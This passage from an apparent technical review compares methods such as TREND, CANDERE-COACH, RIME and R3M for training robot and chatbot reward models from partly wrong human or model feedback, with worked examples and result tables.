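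Huang and colleagues chose three models partly because an odd number avoids tied votes, but the ring involves no voting. A better reason is that a mistake must pass through two other models before it returns to the model that made it, rather than one as in a pair. They didn't test a pair, so their results don't show whether the third model helps. Including it adds little computation, since PEBBLE trains three reward models anyway.

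### A fixed share presupposes an error rate

In the example, a kept share of 0.6 fits the data exactly because six of the ten labels are correct. If only two were wrong, each model would still discard four labels, at least two of them correct. If five were wrong, each model would keep at least one wrong label even if it ranked all ten perfectly. Knowing the teacher's average error rate doesn't remove the problem in small batches, because a teacher who errs 40% of the time gives exactly four wrong answers in only a quarter of batches of ten.

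Huang and colleagues used the same share at error rates of 20%, 30% and 40%. At the 20% error rate, at least half of the labels that each model discarded must have been correct. At the 40% error rate, they also tried shares between 50% and 65%. Performance generally changed little, though it could drop when the share was too high or too low. They advise matching the share to the estimated proportion of correct labels.

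Han and colleagues tested much larger misjudgements on MNIST by changing the proportion of labels that Co-teaching eventually discards.

| Proportion discarded | Pair 45% | Symmetric 50% | Symmetric 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the error rate | 66.7% | 75.9% | 94.9% |
| Three quarters of the error rate | 77.9% | 82.0% | 96.3% |
| The error rate | 87.6% | 91.3% | 97.3% |
| 1.25 times the error rate | 97.9% | 98.6% | 98.9% |
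| 1.5 times the error rate | 69.5% | 79.4% | 99.4% |

Discarding too little left many wrong labels in the training data. Under pair noise, accuracy rose from 87.6% when the share discarded matched the error rate to 97.9% when it was a quarter higher, probably because the wrong labels that survive a filter tend to lie near its cut-off. Discarding still more made accuracy collapse under the heavier noise, which Han and colleagues attribute to a lack of training data. A filter can throw away some correct labels when it has 60,000 digits, but a robot's teacher may supply only a few hundred comparisons.

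The error rate is also unknown outside an experiment. Han and colleagues suggest estimating it from a validation set, but this requires outside evidence in the form of labels more reliable than the ones being filtered. CANDERE-COACH, the filter that Li and colleagues built for evaluative feedback, also assumes that the error rate is known and uses it to set the share of feedback to keep.

### How much of TREND's success comes from filtering

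Huang and colleagues tested TREND on three simulated robot-arm tasks from Meta-World: pressing a button, opening a drawer and using a hammer. They used B-Pref's mistake teacher to compare 50-step segments, but had it reverse 20%, 30% or 40% of its answers instead of 10%. They ran each experiment with five random seeds.

TREND also receives expert demonstrations, which are recordings of the task done well: one for the button, two for the drawer and three for the hammer. The learner imitates them before the teacher answers any questions, in place of PEBBLE's initial exploration, and continues to imitate them while learning from the reward model. The demonstrations are outside evidence, but TREND doesn't use them to decide which labels to believe. They can help the filter only indirectly, because a learner that already reaches for the drawer handle gives the teacher more informative clips to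 compare than one that moves its arm at random.

For a fair comparison, Huang and colleagues gave the same demonstrations to PEBBLE and to RIME, an earlier method for filtering preferences. With 40% of the labels wrong, TREND succeeded in more than 80% of attempts on every task. It led these versions of PEBBLE and RIME by nearly 40 percentage points on the button task, 60 on the drawer task and 70 on the hammer task, so the demonstrations alone can't explain its success.

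They separated the two effects on the button task, again with 40% of the labels wrong.

| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| PEBBLE | complete failure |
| PEBBLE with one demonstration | better, but still poor |
| Ring of filters, no demonstration | about 40% |
| Ring of filters with one demonstration | about 90% |

Filtering alone added about 40 points, and the demonstration added another 50. TREND also beat the other methods that had the same demonstration by nearly 40 points on this task, so filtering seems to have helped about as much with the demonstration as without it. But pressing the button is the easiest of the three tasks. Huang and colleagues don't report these separate effects for the hammer task, where the learner had three demonstrations and filtering could have helped by a quite different amount.

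On the hammer task, the ring performed better than three models that each filtered their own data, and PEBBLE without any filter performed worst. This result supports exchanging selections, but it comes from a single task at a single error rate.

They also found that on the hammer task, when the teacher was wrong 40% of the time, about 80% of the labels left after filtering were correct. Out of 100 labels, the filter kept about 48 correct and 12 wrong ones, and discarded 28 wrong and 12 correct ones. In the terms used earlier for evaluative feedback, the average signal per label rose from 0.2 to 0.6. Reaching 80% accuracy by majority vote instead would take 17 independent answers to every question.

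The 12 wrong labels remain because they have small losses, so many of them probably concern near-ties, where a mistake does little harm. Others may match a mistake that the reward models already make, and these are more dangerous because they reinforce it. The 12 discarded correct labels probably include some that could have corrected such a mistake.

### A vision-language model as the teacher

Huang and colleagues also replaced the scripted teacher with Gemini-1.5-Flash, a 2024 Google model. It received a text description of the task and images of two segments, and it could answer "no preference", in which case TREND skipped the pair. On the drawer task, 36.4% of its labels were wrong. RL-VLM-F, a method that learns from such labels without filtering them, succeeded about 20% of the time, or about 40% with one demonstration. TREND succeeded about 90% of the time, but its standard setting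 for this task is two demonstrations, so part of its lead may come from the extra one.

This teacher's errors were probably feature-dependent, so the result on the drawer task suggests that TREND can tolerate at least some such noise. On the button and hammer tasks, up to 50% of the labels were wrong, and both TREND and the unfiltered method did poorly. Without a majority of correct labels, the reward models' losses can't separate right answers from wrong ones. Gemini-1.5-Flash is well behind today's models, so these error rates are a poor guide to how a current model would do.

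### Two filters on human preferences

Few methods use exactly two models to filter human feedback. The clearest example is *Two Minds Better Than One* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for the reward models that help train chatbots. It uses HH-RLHF, about 161,000 comparisons in which people judged which of two chatbot replies was more helpful or less harmful. As in Co-teaching, each of two reward models selects the comparisons on which its loss is small and passes them to the other. Before each epoch, the method also sorts the comparisons from easy to hard so that the two models improve at a similar pace.

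Zhang and colleagues randomly reversed 0%, 20% or 40% of the human labels and trained several versions. The table shows how often each version scored the better reply higher on RewardBench, a separate test.

| Training method | 0% reversed | 20% reversed | 40% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, no filter | 66.5% | 65.8% | 64.4% |
| One model filtering for itself | 71.2% | 70.4% | 67.6% |
| One model, no filter, easy comparisons first | 73.7% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
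| Two models filtering for each other | 75.1% | 74.1% | 72.3% |
| Two models filtering for each other, easy comparisons first | 77.6% | 76.2% | 74.4% |

Two models that filtered for each other beat one that filtered for itself at every error rate. But training a model on the easy comparisons first, without discarding any, also beat self-filtering. Adding mutual filtering to this ordering gained another three to four points, so the filter accounts for less than half of the full method's advantage over an ordinary reward model. The ordering is related to small-loss selection because it puts first the comparisons that a model already predicts well.

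Training the two models together helped more than just having a second model. Averaging two reward models trained separately on the unaltered human labels gave 68.8%, while the two trained together scored 76.4% and 77.6% individually. The exchange made reversed labels only slightly easier to spot. With 40% of the labels reversed, Zhang and colleagues examined the 40% with the highest losses. In their method 83% of these were reversed, compared with 78% for an ordinary reward model, so most of the ability to detect errors came from the losses themselves.

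With 40% of the labels reversed, discarding 30% gave 74.4%, while discarding 40% gave only 69.8%. The best result therefore came from keeping more than the share of unreversed labels, whereas Co-teaching on MNIST did best by keeping less. No simple rule for setting the share fits both experiments.

Zhang and colleagues know which labels they reversed, but not which original human labels were mistaken. They cite an estimate that 20% to 30% of HH-RLHF labels are unreliable. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) flagged 39% of the labels in the same collection using Cleanlab, a program that searches for probable labelling errors. A filter set to discard 20% and one set to discard 39% would treat nearly one label in five differently.

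It isn't always clear what counts as an error, either. Zhang and colleagues found that in one of the comparisons with persistently high losses, the human annotator had preferred advice on where to hide evidence to a polite refusal. The annotator may have pressed the wrong button or deliberately chosen the reply that answered the question. The loss would be high in both cases, and a second model trained on the same labels has no extra information to distinguish them.

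## CANDERE-COACH: a classifier that filters good-or-bad verdicts

A single network can also filter feedback if it first learns from a few verdicts that are certainly correct. In CANDERE-COACH, Li and colleagues use a small network of this kind, called the classifier, to protect a learner that receives evaluative feedback. The classifier's losses indicate which of an unreliable teacher's verdicts are likely mistakes. *CANOR COACH* (Li, 2024), a master's thesis at the University of Alberta, describes the method in more detail and adds several experiments.

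### A teacher with a limited supply of verdicts

The learner never receives a reward. Every ten steps, a scripted teacher compares the learner's latest action with the one an expert policy would choose. Li and colleagues trained this policy beforehand on the task's reward. The correct verdict is "good" if the two actions match and "bad" otherwise, even for an action that would have worked almost as well. The teacher then reverses each verdict with a fixed probability.

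CANDERE-COACH takes its learning rule from Deep COACH, which changes the learner's policy $\pi_\theta$ in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\cdot f\big].$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the learner chooses action $a$ in situation $s$. The verdict $f$ is +1 for "good", which makes the action more likely, or −1 for "bad", which makes it less likely.

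Li and colleagues used three tasks. In Cart Pole, the learner pushes a cart left or right to keep a rod upright, and the teacher gives at most 1,000 verdicts. In Door Key, the learner has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, and the limit is 500 verdicts. In Lunar Lander, the hardest of the three, it lands a spacecraft using three thrusters, and the limit is 5,000.

They set these budgets so that Deep COACH could solve each task with perfect feedback but might fail with heavy noise. In Cart Pole, 1,000 correct verdicts brought it close to the maximum score, while 750 did not. The limited budgets test the filter where it can help most, because plain Deep COACH can cope with a 40% error rate in Cart Pole if feedback is unlimited. With only 1,000 verdicts, its performance deteriorated badly, and over time it even lost some of what it had learned. One likely reason is that it kept training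 on the same stored mistakes after the teacher stopped answering.

### How the filter works

The full algorithm pretrains the classifier on the clean set (a small collection of correct verdicts) and then repeats the following steps, where $\varepsilon$ is the teacher's error rate.

1. The learner acts, and the program stores the teacher's verdicts.
2. The program draws a batch of stored verdicts, 256 in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, and ranks them by the classifier's loss.
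3. It keeps the share $1-\varepsilon$ with the smallest losses, which is small-loss selection.
4. It reverses some of the remaining verdicts, starting with the largest loss, and discards the others.
5. The policy and the classifier both train on the kept and reversed verdicts.

Li gives the number of reversed verdicts as $\varepsilon \times b \times r$, where $\varepsilon$ is the error rate, $b$ is the batch size, and $r$ is a setting of 0.6 in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and 0.8 in Door Key. In a batch of ten at a 40% error rate, the filter keeps six verdicts. With $r = 0.6$, the formula gives 2.4, so the filter reverses about two of the remaining four and discards the other two. The table uses invented probabilities for such a batch.

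| Verdict | Teacher | Probability the classifier gives the teacher's verdict | Loss | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 95% | 0.05 | kept |
| 2 | right | 90% | 0.11 | kept |
| 3 | right | 85% | 0.16 | kept |
| 4 | right | 80% | 0.22 | kept |
| 5 | wrong | 65% | 0.43 | kept |
| 6 | right | 60% | 0.51 | kept |
| 7 | right | 45% | 0.80 | discarded |
| 8 | wrong | 35% | 1.05 | discarded |
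| 9 | wrong | 20% | 1.61 | reversed |
| 10 | wrong | 10% | 2.30 | reversed |

The original batch has six correct verdicts and four wrong ones, a surplus of two correct verdicts. Of the six verdicts the program keeps, five are correct and one is wrong, a surplus of four. The program also corrects verdicts 9 and 10 by reversing them, so the learner trains on seven correct verdicts and one wrong one, a surplus of six.

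Reversal works because there are only two possible verdicts, so reversing a wrong one makes it right. It does better than discarding as long as more than half of the reversed verdicts were wrong. Verdicts 7 and 8 show why the filter doesn't reverse verdicts in the middle of the ranking. One is right and the other is wrong, so reversing both would add one correct and one incorrect label and leave the surplus unchanged.

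### What the clean set adds

The clean set comes from the same expert policy as the teacher's verdicts, but without the errors. For each of a small number of situations, the expert supplies the best action. The program labels that action "good" and every other action "bad". Cart Pole has two actions, so 25 situations yield 50 labels. Lunar Lander has four, so 150 situations yield 600. Door Key has seven, so 12 situations yield 84.

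The clean set is much smaller than the set of unreliable verdicts (12 situations against 500 verdicts in Door Key, for example), but each situation in it reveals the right action, whereas a "bad" from the teacher rules out only one of seven actions. The clean set is therefore closer to a short demonstration than to a sample of ordinary feedback. Whoever supplies it must know the correct action in every chosen situation, which is more than the teacher has to know.

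Where the situations come from also matters. In Cart Pole, the program sampled them evenly across a wide range of positions and speeds. In Lunar Lander, sampling evenly would mostly have produced situations the learner never visits, so the program drew them from runs that mixed expert and random actions in equal parts.

In both Door Key and Lunar Lander, "bad" labels greatly outnumber "good" ones, so a classifier could get a low average loss by predicting "bad" almost every time. Li and colleagues therefore pretrained their classifier with focal loss, a version of cross-entropy that gives more weight to the rarer label and to examples the classifier still predicts poorly.

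### Results at error rates up to 40%

Li and colleagues ran each experiment ten times with different random seeds. They compared CANDERE-COACH with two versions of Deep COACH that received the same number of unreliable verdicts. One version also received as much correct feedback as CANDERE-COACH, on situations it had visited, and the other received the same clean labels as CANDERE-COACH. Any advantage over the second version must therefore come from how CANDERE-COACH used those labels.

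At a 30% error rate, CANDERE-COACH beat both versions of Deep COACH on all three tasks. In Lunar Lander, where a score of 200 counts as success, neither version of Deep COACH reached 200. At 40%, CANDERE-COACH still learned Cart Pole, although its performance was unstable. It did best in Door Key and Lunar Lander, but its average score in Lunar Lander ended below 200. The abstract's claim that the learner succeeds with up to 40% wrong feedback therefore overstates the result for Lunar Lander, the hardest task.

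The filter mattered less when only 20% of the feedback was wrong. Deep COACH with the clean set also did well in Cart Pole and Door Key at that rate, and the filter made a clear difference only in Lunar Lander. Li and colleagues also added the filter to Deep TAMER, a neural-network version of TAMER, and tested it on Cart Pole. The combination learned successfully at 30%. At 40% it did much worse, but still beat unfiltered Deep TAMER.

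To see which parts of the method mattered, the researchers first removed the reversal step, then also stopped the classifier from learning after pretraining. The table shows how many clean situations each version had when it beat the baselines.

| Task and error rate | Fixed classifier, no reversal | Classifier keeps learning, no reversal | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole, 30% | 30 | 25 | 20 |
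| Cart Pole, 40% | 30 | 30 | 25 |
| Door Key, 30% | failed with 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Door Key, 40% | failed with 12 | failed with 12 | 12 |
| Lunar Lander, 30% | failed with 150 | failed with 150 | 150 |
| Lunar Lander, 40% | failed with 150 | failed with 150 | 150 |

The middle version was at best marginally successful in Door Key, since Li and colleagues also describe its performance there as almost the same as the baselines'. So without reversal, the method worked reliably only in Cart Pole.

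A fixed classifier's predictions get worse as the learner improves, because the learner reaches situations unlike those in the clean set. In Cart Pole at a 30% error rate, a fixed classifier that started from 25 clean situations passed on verdicts that were only about 70% correct, no better than the unfiltered feedback. When the classifier kept learning, the figure rose to about 95%, probably because 70% of the verdicts it trained on were already correct, enough to teach it the right pattern in new situations. At a 40% error rate, where correct verdicts have a smaller majority, the share of correct verdicts fell and then fluctuated.

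Continued learning can also reinforce the classifier's own mistakes, a confirmation bias that Co-teaching uses a second network to avoid. In Lunar Lander, the version that kept learning but didn't reverse any verdicts did worse than Deep COACH with no filter. The classifier had a more complicated task to learn here, and Li and colleagues attribute the poor result to the wrong verdicts it learned from during training. Adding reversal made the method work on this task, perhaps because it turned some of the worst mistakes into correct training examples, but the experiment doesn't isolate the reason.

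A poor filter can do harm even when feedback is plentiful. With unlimited verdicts, 40% of them wrong, a fixed classifier with 30 clean situations helped the learner master Cart Pole faster than Deep COACH did, but a classifier with too small a clean set kept performance very low.

For Cart Pole, Li also tried a simpler rule that kept only the verdicts matching the classifier's prediction. It did much worse than ranking by loss. A classifier trained on so few examples often predicts the wrong verdict, but according to Li its losses can still indicate which verdicts are more likely to be correct.

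### Does the learner know the error rate?

CANDERE-COACH relies on a known error rate. Li tried to estimate it in Cart Pole by counting contradictions between verdicts in similar situations. Two verdicts contradict each other if the teacher calls the same action good in one situation and bad in the other, or calls two different actions good. Li assumed that a verdict that contradicts many others is wrong.

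| True error rate | Average estimate from 500 verdicts | Average estimate from 5,000 verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.4% | 14.0% |
| 20% | 14.6% | 23.5% |
| 30% | 21.8% | 32.4% |
| 40% | 28.4% | 38.2% |

With 5,000 verdicts, the estimated error rates are within about four percentage points of the truth, but 5,000 is five times the whole Cart Pole budget. With 500 verdicts, the method estimated a 40% error rate as 28%. A filter set to 28% would keep about 72 of every 100 verdicts, although only 60 are correct. Even if it ranked every correct verdict above every wrong one, about 16% of the verdicts it kept would be wrong.

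Contradictions measure inconsistency, which isn't the same as error. If a teacher judges the same action in the same situation twice, the verdicts differ 18% of the time whether the error rate is 10% or 90%.

### Are most verdicts correct?

All the experiments kept the error rate below one half. The highest was 45%, in a Cart Pole test that Li ran with a fixed classifier and no reversal. In that test, 35 clean situations were enough for the learner to perform well. Li justifies the limit by saying that a learner can never succeed with more wrong labels than correct ones. *Interactively shaping robot behaviour with unlabeled human instructions* (2019) reports the same limit on two tasks for learners that received a verdict at every step and had no filter.

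Li's "never" is too strong for a learner with a set of clean labels, because it could compare the teacher's verdicts with those labels and detect whether they usually disagreed. Neither Li's thesis nor the CANDERE-COACH paper tests this.

### Are the errors constant and independent of the situation?

In Li and colleagues' experiments, the teacher's error rate never changes and its errors are uniform noise. A person who gets tired, however, makes more mistakes over time. Suppose the error rate rises from 10% to 40% and the program uses the average, 25%, throughout. With $r = 0.6$, it reverses 15 verdicts in every 100. Early on, only 10 are wrong, so it turns at least five correct verdicts into wrong ones. Later, only 60 are correct but it keeps 75, so at least 15 of those it keeps are wrong.

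A lenient teacher breaks the second condition. Suppose half of the learner's actions are bad, and the teacher calls 60% of these good but never criticises a good action. The overall error rate is 30%, a level CANDERE-COACH handled on all three tasks. But the average verdict on a bad action is +0.2, so the feedback encourages bad actions. The clean set might help the classifier catch some of these errors at first, but continued training on the teacher's verdicts could make it catch fewer.

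Another way to handle such a teacher is to reweight its verdicts instead of deciding which to believe. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) uses an automated judge to decide whether a program has completed a task on a computer, and describes corrections for different rates of false approval and false rejection. For the lenient teacher, such a correction would count each "good" as +1 and each "bad" as −4. The average for a bad action is then $0.6(1) + 0.4(-4) = -1$, the same as a perfect teacher would give. But the learner would have to know both error rates, and the rare "bad" verdicts would carry so much weight that a small sample could easily mislead it.

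### Are there any clean labels?

Li and colleagues tested the method with errors in the pretraining set, but only in Cart Pole. The full method still performed well with 10% or 20% of the labels wrong, though not as well as with a clean set. The version without reversal did no better than Deep COACH. At 30%, the full method lost its advantage too, so it works without clean labels only at the lower error rates, where a filter is least needed.

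A small clean set is still a common starting point. *CleanRM* (2026) presents a way to train reward models for language models. Its test keeps 5% of the original training data clean and adds artificial errors to the rest. The chance of an error varies between examples, so the test is harder in that respect than CANDERE-COACH's, which uses uniform noise.

### What Li and colleagues plan to do next

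In the CANDERE-COACH paper, Li and colleagues plan to extend the method to preferences, test it with non-symmetric and feature-dependent noise, and run a study with human subjects. In the thesis, Li also proposes future work on better ways to estimate the error rate from little data, noise that changes over time, and tasks with continuous actions, such as choosing how hard to push rather than only whether to push left or right. Continuous actions would probably require a larger clean set. Li also expects that the filter could be added to PEBBLE and other preference-based algorithms.

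Neither list includes a pair of filtering models or a way to detect bad teachers. Both texts cite Co-teaching as earlier work on noisy labels and borrow its small-loss selection, but not its second network. The 2026 study by Li, Kethireddy and Das takes up two of the planned extensions, preferences and feature-dependent noise.

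## RIME: one reward model that discards or reverses suspect preferences

CANDERE-COACH needs some clean labels and the teacher's error rate to filter verdicts. RIME, which Cheng and colleagues built on PEBBLE, needs neither. It keeps every preference whose loss under the reward model is below a threshold, instead of keeping a fixed share, so it can keep nearly all of a careful teacher's preferences and far fewer of a careless teacher's.

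### Two thresholds

Each time new answers arrive, the program computes the reward model's loss on every stored preference and compares it with two thresholds.

- If the loss is below the lower threshold, the program keeps the teacher's label.
- If the loss is above the upper threshold, it reverses the label.
- If the loss is in between, it leaves the preference out of this round of training.

Cheng and colleagues define the thresholds in terms of Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For any answer other than a tie, the divergence equals the cross-entropy loss. Preferences left out of one round stay in storage and can be used again when the reward model has improved.

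The upper threshold is $3\ln 10$, or about 6.9, on every task. A loss above it means that the reward model assigns the teacher's answer a probability below 1 in 1,000. RIME reverses only preferences with losses this high, whereas CANDERE-COACH reverses a set share of every batch.

### Where the lower threshold comes from

Suppose the reward model's loss on correct labels is at most $\rho$, for example $\rho = 0.3$. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the label.

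1. The model gives every correct answer a probability of at least $e^{-0.3} = 0.74$.
2. It therefore gives every wrong answer a probability of at most $1 - 0.74 = 0.26$.
3. A flipped label therefore has a loss of at least $-\ln 0.26 = 1.35$.

Any threshold between 0.3 and 1.35 would separate the correct labels from the flipped ones perfectly. In general, the lowest possible loss on a flipped label is $-\ln(1-e^{-\rho})$, which Cheng and colleagues approximate as $-\ln\rho + \rho/2$. For $\rho = 0.3$, the approximation gives $1.20 + 0.15 = 1.35$, which matches the exact value to two decimal places.

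| Highest loss on a correct label | Lowest possible loss on a flipped label |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2.35 |
| 0.30 | 1.35 |
| 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1.00 | 0.46 |

The gap closes at a loss of 0.69, where the model may give a correct label a probability as low as 50%. Above that, some flipped labels can have smaller losses than some correct ones, so no threshold is certain to separate them.

The program can't measure $\rho$ directly because it has no record of which labels are correct, so it uses the highest loss among the labels in the previous update instead. If a wrong label with a loss of 0.6 gets into that set, the estimate of $\rho$ rises from 0.3 to 0.6 and the threshold falls from 1.35 to 0.81. The stricter filter is also more likely to reject correct labels that the model predicts poorly.

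The method suits B-Pref's mistake teacher, which reverses even easy answers. According to *Residual Reward Models* (2025), "no reward function can explain" the resulting labels. A good reward model has a high loss on them. The stochastic teacher's errors are harder to catch, because a flipped label on a close pair has a loss of only about 0.69 even under a perfect reward model.

### A tolerance that shrinks during training

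A correct label can also have a high loss because the learner has moved on to behaviour the reward model hasn't seen before. Cheng and colleagues therefore raise the threshold by a tolerance:

$$\tau_{\text{lower}} = -\ln\rho + \frac{\rho}{2} + \beta_t\, s.$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation of the losses, and $\beta_t$ falls steadily from 3 to 1. On the walking and running tasks, it reaches 1 after 60 passes through the training data. With $\rho = 0.3$ and an invented value of $s = 0.5$, the threshold falls from 2.85 to 1.85. This means the program leaves out labels that the reward model gives a probability below 6% at the start, and below 16% by the end.

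This schedule worked much better than a fixed threshold. On a task of teaching a two-legged robot to walk, with 30% of the labels wrong, RIME scored 741 and the best of five fixed thresholds scored 468. RIME's threshold ended at 0.97, but a threshold fixed at 0.9 scored only 256, so the leniency at the start seems to have mattered more than the final value.

On a task in which a robot arm presses a button, RIME's threshold ended at 0.71. At that threshold, the filter kept only labels to which the reward model gave a probability of at least 49%, almost exactly the labels that matched the model's own predictions. The formula can produce a threshold this low only if the estimate of $\rho$ is about 0.7 or more. The theorem guarantees no gap between correct and flipped labels when $\rho$ is that high, so it doesn't explain why the filter worked well on this task.

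### Why the filter needs a good start

Suppose an early reward model gives a lunge a 95% chance of being preferred to a steady step. The teacher correctly prefers the step, so the label has a loss of 3.0. If the threshold for discarding labels is below 3.0, the program discards this one, which could have helped correct the model. The model may then grow more confident that the lunge is better. If its confidence passes 99.9%, the program reverses the teacher's correct label and trains on the reversed version.

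Errors in the reward model also grow when the learner adds up future rewards. Cheng and colleagues prove that if the model's scores are off by an average of $\delta$ per step, the learner's estimates of total future reward can be off by up to $\delta/(1-\gamma)$ on average, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor for later rewards. They set $\gamma$ to 0.99, so the error can grow a hundredfold.

RIME addresses this with a warm start. During PEBBLE's initial exploration, the learner earns an intrinsic reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. PEBBLE then keeps the policy network, which chooses the learner's actions, but resets the network that estimates future reward and starts the reward model from random weights. RIME trains the reward model to predict the intrinsic reward during exploration and keeps all three networks, so the learner can build on what it has learned when the teacher's answers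 begin to arrive.

A reward model trained on novelty hasn't yet learned the teacher's preferences, so it might score an unusual fall above an ordinary step. Cheng and colleagues argue only that it contains more information than a randomly initialized network. RIME's filter is lenient early in training, which gives the teacher's answers time to correct the model.

### Results on six tasks

Cheng and colleagues used B-Pref's mistake teacher at five error rates up to 30%. They compared RIME with PEBBLE and three later methods that aim to learn from fewer labels. SURF creates extra training examples and labels some of them itself, RUNE encourages the learner to explore where the reward models are uncertain, and MRN adjusts the reward model based on the learner's performance. The table gives averages over all five error rates, with ten runs at each. The first three tasks are scored in points and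 the last three by success rate.

| Task | PEBBLE | SURF | RUNE | MRN | RIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged robot, walking | 692 | 211 | 584 | 537 | 838 |
| Two-legged robot, running | 605 | 341 | 424 | 539 | 602 |
| Four-legged robot, walking | 209 | 126 | 153 | 140 | 416 |
| Robot arm, pressing a button | 50% | 43% | 27% | 43% | 86% |
| Robot arm, sweeping a ball into a hole | 19% | 16% | 15% | 15% | 52% |
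| Robot arm, hammering | 26% | 11% | 12% | 6% | 42% |

RIME did best on every task except running, where it tied with PEBBLE. All three methods designed to need fewer labels did worse than PEBBLE on every task. Methods that learn more from each label probably also learn more from the wrong labels.

The same filter settings worked across all the error rates, but Cheng and colleagues doubled the number of labels for error rates of 20% or more, from 500 to 1,000 on the two-legged walking task. The hammering task needed 80,000 labels at a 30% error rate.

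### How much each part contributes

The next table shows what happened when Cheng and colleagues removed parts of the method, with five runs of each version.

| Version | Walking, 10% wrong | Walking, 30% wrong | Button, 10% wrong | Button, 30% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 749 | 431 | 93% | 22% |
| Warm start only | 821 | 483 | 93% | 26% |
| Discarding and reversal, no warm start | 688 | 457 | 97% | 65% |
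| Warm start and reversal, no discarding | 886 | 492 | 90% | 35% |
| Warm start and discarding, no reversal | 842 | 693 | 97% | 51% |
| Full method | 909 | 741 | 100% | 80% |

On the walking task with 30% of the labels wrong, the filter alone added 26 points to PEBBLE's score and the warm start alone added 52, but together they added 310. With 10% of the labels wrong, the filter alone did worse than PEBBLE. On the button task, which had twenty times as many labels, the filter alone helped considerably.

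Reversing suspect preferences raised the success rate on the button task from 51% to 80% when 30% of the labels were wrong. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reversed the 20% of comparisons with the weakest estimated preference when training a reward model for chatbots, and the reward model learned more effectively.

Cheng and colleagues also tested other defences added to PEBBLE, again with 30% of the labels wrong. The strongest was adaptive denoising training (ADT), a form of small-loss selection that drops a growing share of the labels with the highest losses. It scored 572 on the walking task and 74% on the button task, below the full RIME on both. But ADT had no warm start, and without one RIME's filter scored lower than ADT, at 457 and 65%, though results varied widely between runs. ADT dropped at most 30% of the labels, which happened to match the error rate.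 These results therefore give little reason to prefer RIME's thresholds to a fixed share when the error rate is known, but the thresholds have the advantage of not requiring that rate.

The warm start also helps with a reliable teacher. With B-Pref's oracle, which gives no wrong labels to remove, RIME scored 959 on the walking task and PEBBLE scored 877. Yang and colleagues provide related evidence that preparation helps. Their method first learns a general representation of behaviour without rewards, and its performance on a simulated walking robot fell noticeably only when 20% of the labels were reversed.

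### Where RIME breaks down

Filtering can hurt performance when labels are scarce and errors are common. On the hammering task, with 20,000 labels and 30% of them wrong, RIME succeeded in 2% of attempts, compared with 16% for PEBBLE.

RIME also failed when fewer than half the labels were wrong. On the two-legged walking task, its score fell from 647 at a 35% error rate to 498 at 40% and 164 at 45%. With ten times as many labels (10,000), it scored 313 at 45%, which Cheng and colleagues still count as a failure. With 10,000 labels at a 50% error rate, where the labels contain no information about the task, it scored 217, so labels with a small correct majority were only slightly more useful than random ones. On the running task, RIME failed at 40%.

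If most labels are correct and the learner counts all of them, more data should eventually lead it to the right answer. But a filter that relies on a poor reward model may discard a large share of the correct labels, and any additional labels pass through the same faulty filter.

### Five students and a backflip

To test RIME with people, Cheng and colleagues recruited five students from fields unrelated to robotics and asked them to train a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. They gave the students no guidance beyond this goal. The students compared pairs of short clips in batches of ten, with a limit of 100 comparisons. For each student, one robot learned with RIME and another with PEBBLE. The program mixed the clips from both, so the students didn't know which algorithm they were teaching.

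Nearly 40% of the teachers' answers contradicted a reward function that experts had written for the backflip. RIME still learned much better than PEBBLE, and its robot performed several backflips in a row.

This success is surprising, since RIME performed poorly with a 40% error rate in simulation, even with thousands of labels. The students' mistakes were probably not spread evenly across the comparisons. If most involved clips that were almost equally good, they would have done little damage. Some may not have been mistakes, because a student can have a reasonable idea of a good backflip that differs from the experts' formula. The trial shows that RIME can learn from untrained people, but five students and one task are too few to show how well RIME performs when 40% of human answers are truly wrong.

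### Blending labels, limiting their influence and eliminating rewards cautiously

Other methods reduce the effect of wrong labels without deciding which ones to discard. MCP (Heo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) mixes pairs of labelled comparisons. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as an adaptation of mixup, which creates new training examples by blending existing ones. Suppose a blend takes 70% of a comparison correctly labelled $(1,0)$ and 30% of one wrongly labelled $(0,1)$. The new label is $(0.7,0.3)$ instead of $(1,0)$, so the wrong label has less effect. But wrong labels also spread into the new examples, as Xie and colleagues note. If 20% of the labels are wrong, 36% of random pairs contain at least one wrong label.

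R3M, from Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, treats wrong labels as rare outliers. Let $g_i$ be the reward model's score for the segment the teacher preferred in comparison $i$, minus its score for the other segment. R3M adds a correction $\delta_i$ to this difference and penalises the correction by $\lambda|\delta_i|$, so that most corrections stay at zero. The best correction is

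$$\delta_i = \max\left\{\ln\left(\frac{1}{\lambda}-1\right) - g_i,\; 0\right\}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$, a label that the model already predicts well ($g_i = 3$) needs no correction, while a label that contradicts the model ($g_i = -3$) gets a correction of 5.2. This correction reduces the contradicting label's effect on the scores from about twenty times that of the other label, as in ordinary training, to about twice. R3M therefore keeps wrong labels but prevents any one of them from dominating.

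Bukharin and colleagues prove that R3M recovers the true reward if the number of wrong labels grows more slowly than the total number of labels. A teacher who is wrong 10% of the time doesn't meet this condition, because the mistakes grow in proportion to the labels. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* seeks guarantees for this harder case, in which a fixed share of the comparisons is corrupt.

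R3M beat ordinary training in 26 of 27 combinations of task, type of error and error level. It helped least when the teacher reversed the clearest comparisons. At the highest error level, which works out to a quarter of the labels, a simulated running robot earned 21% of what it would have earned with the true reward, compared with 9% without R3M. Bukharin and colleagues also applied R3M to human judgements of chatbot replies. They found suspect labels in 1.2% of the HH-RLHF comparisons, whereas Pan and colleagues flagged 39%, so the number of labels that look wrong evidently depends heavily on the detection method.

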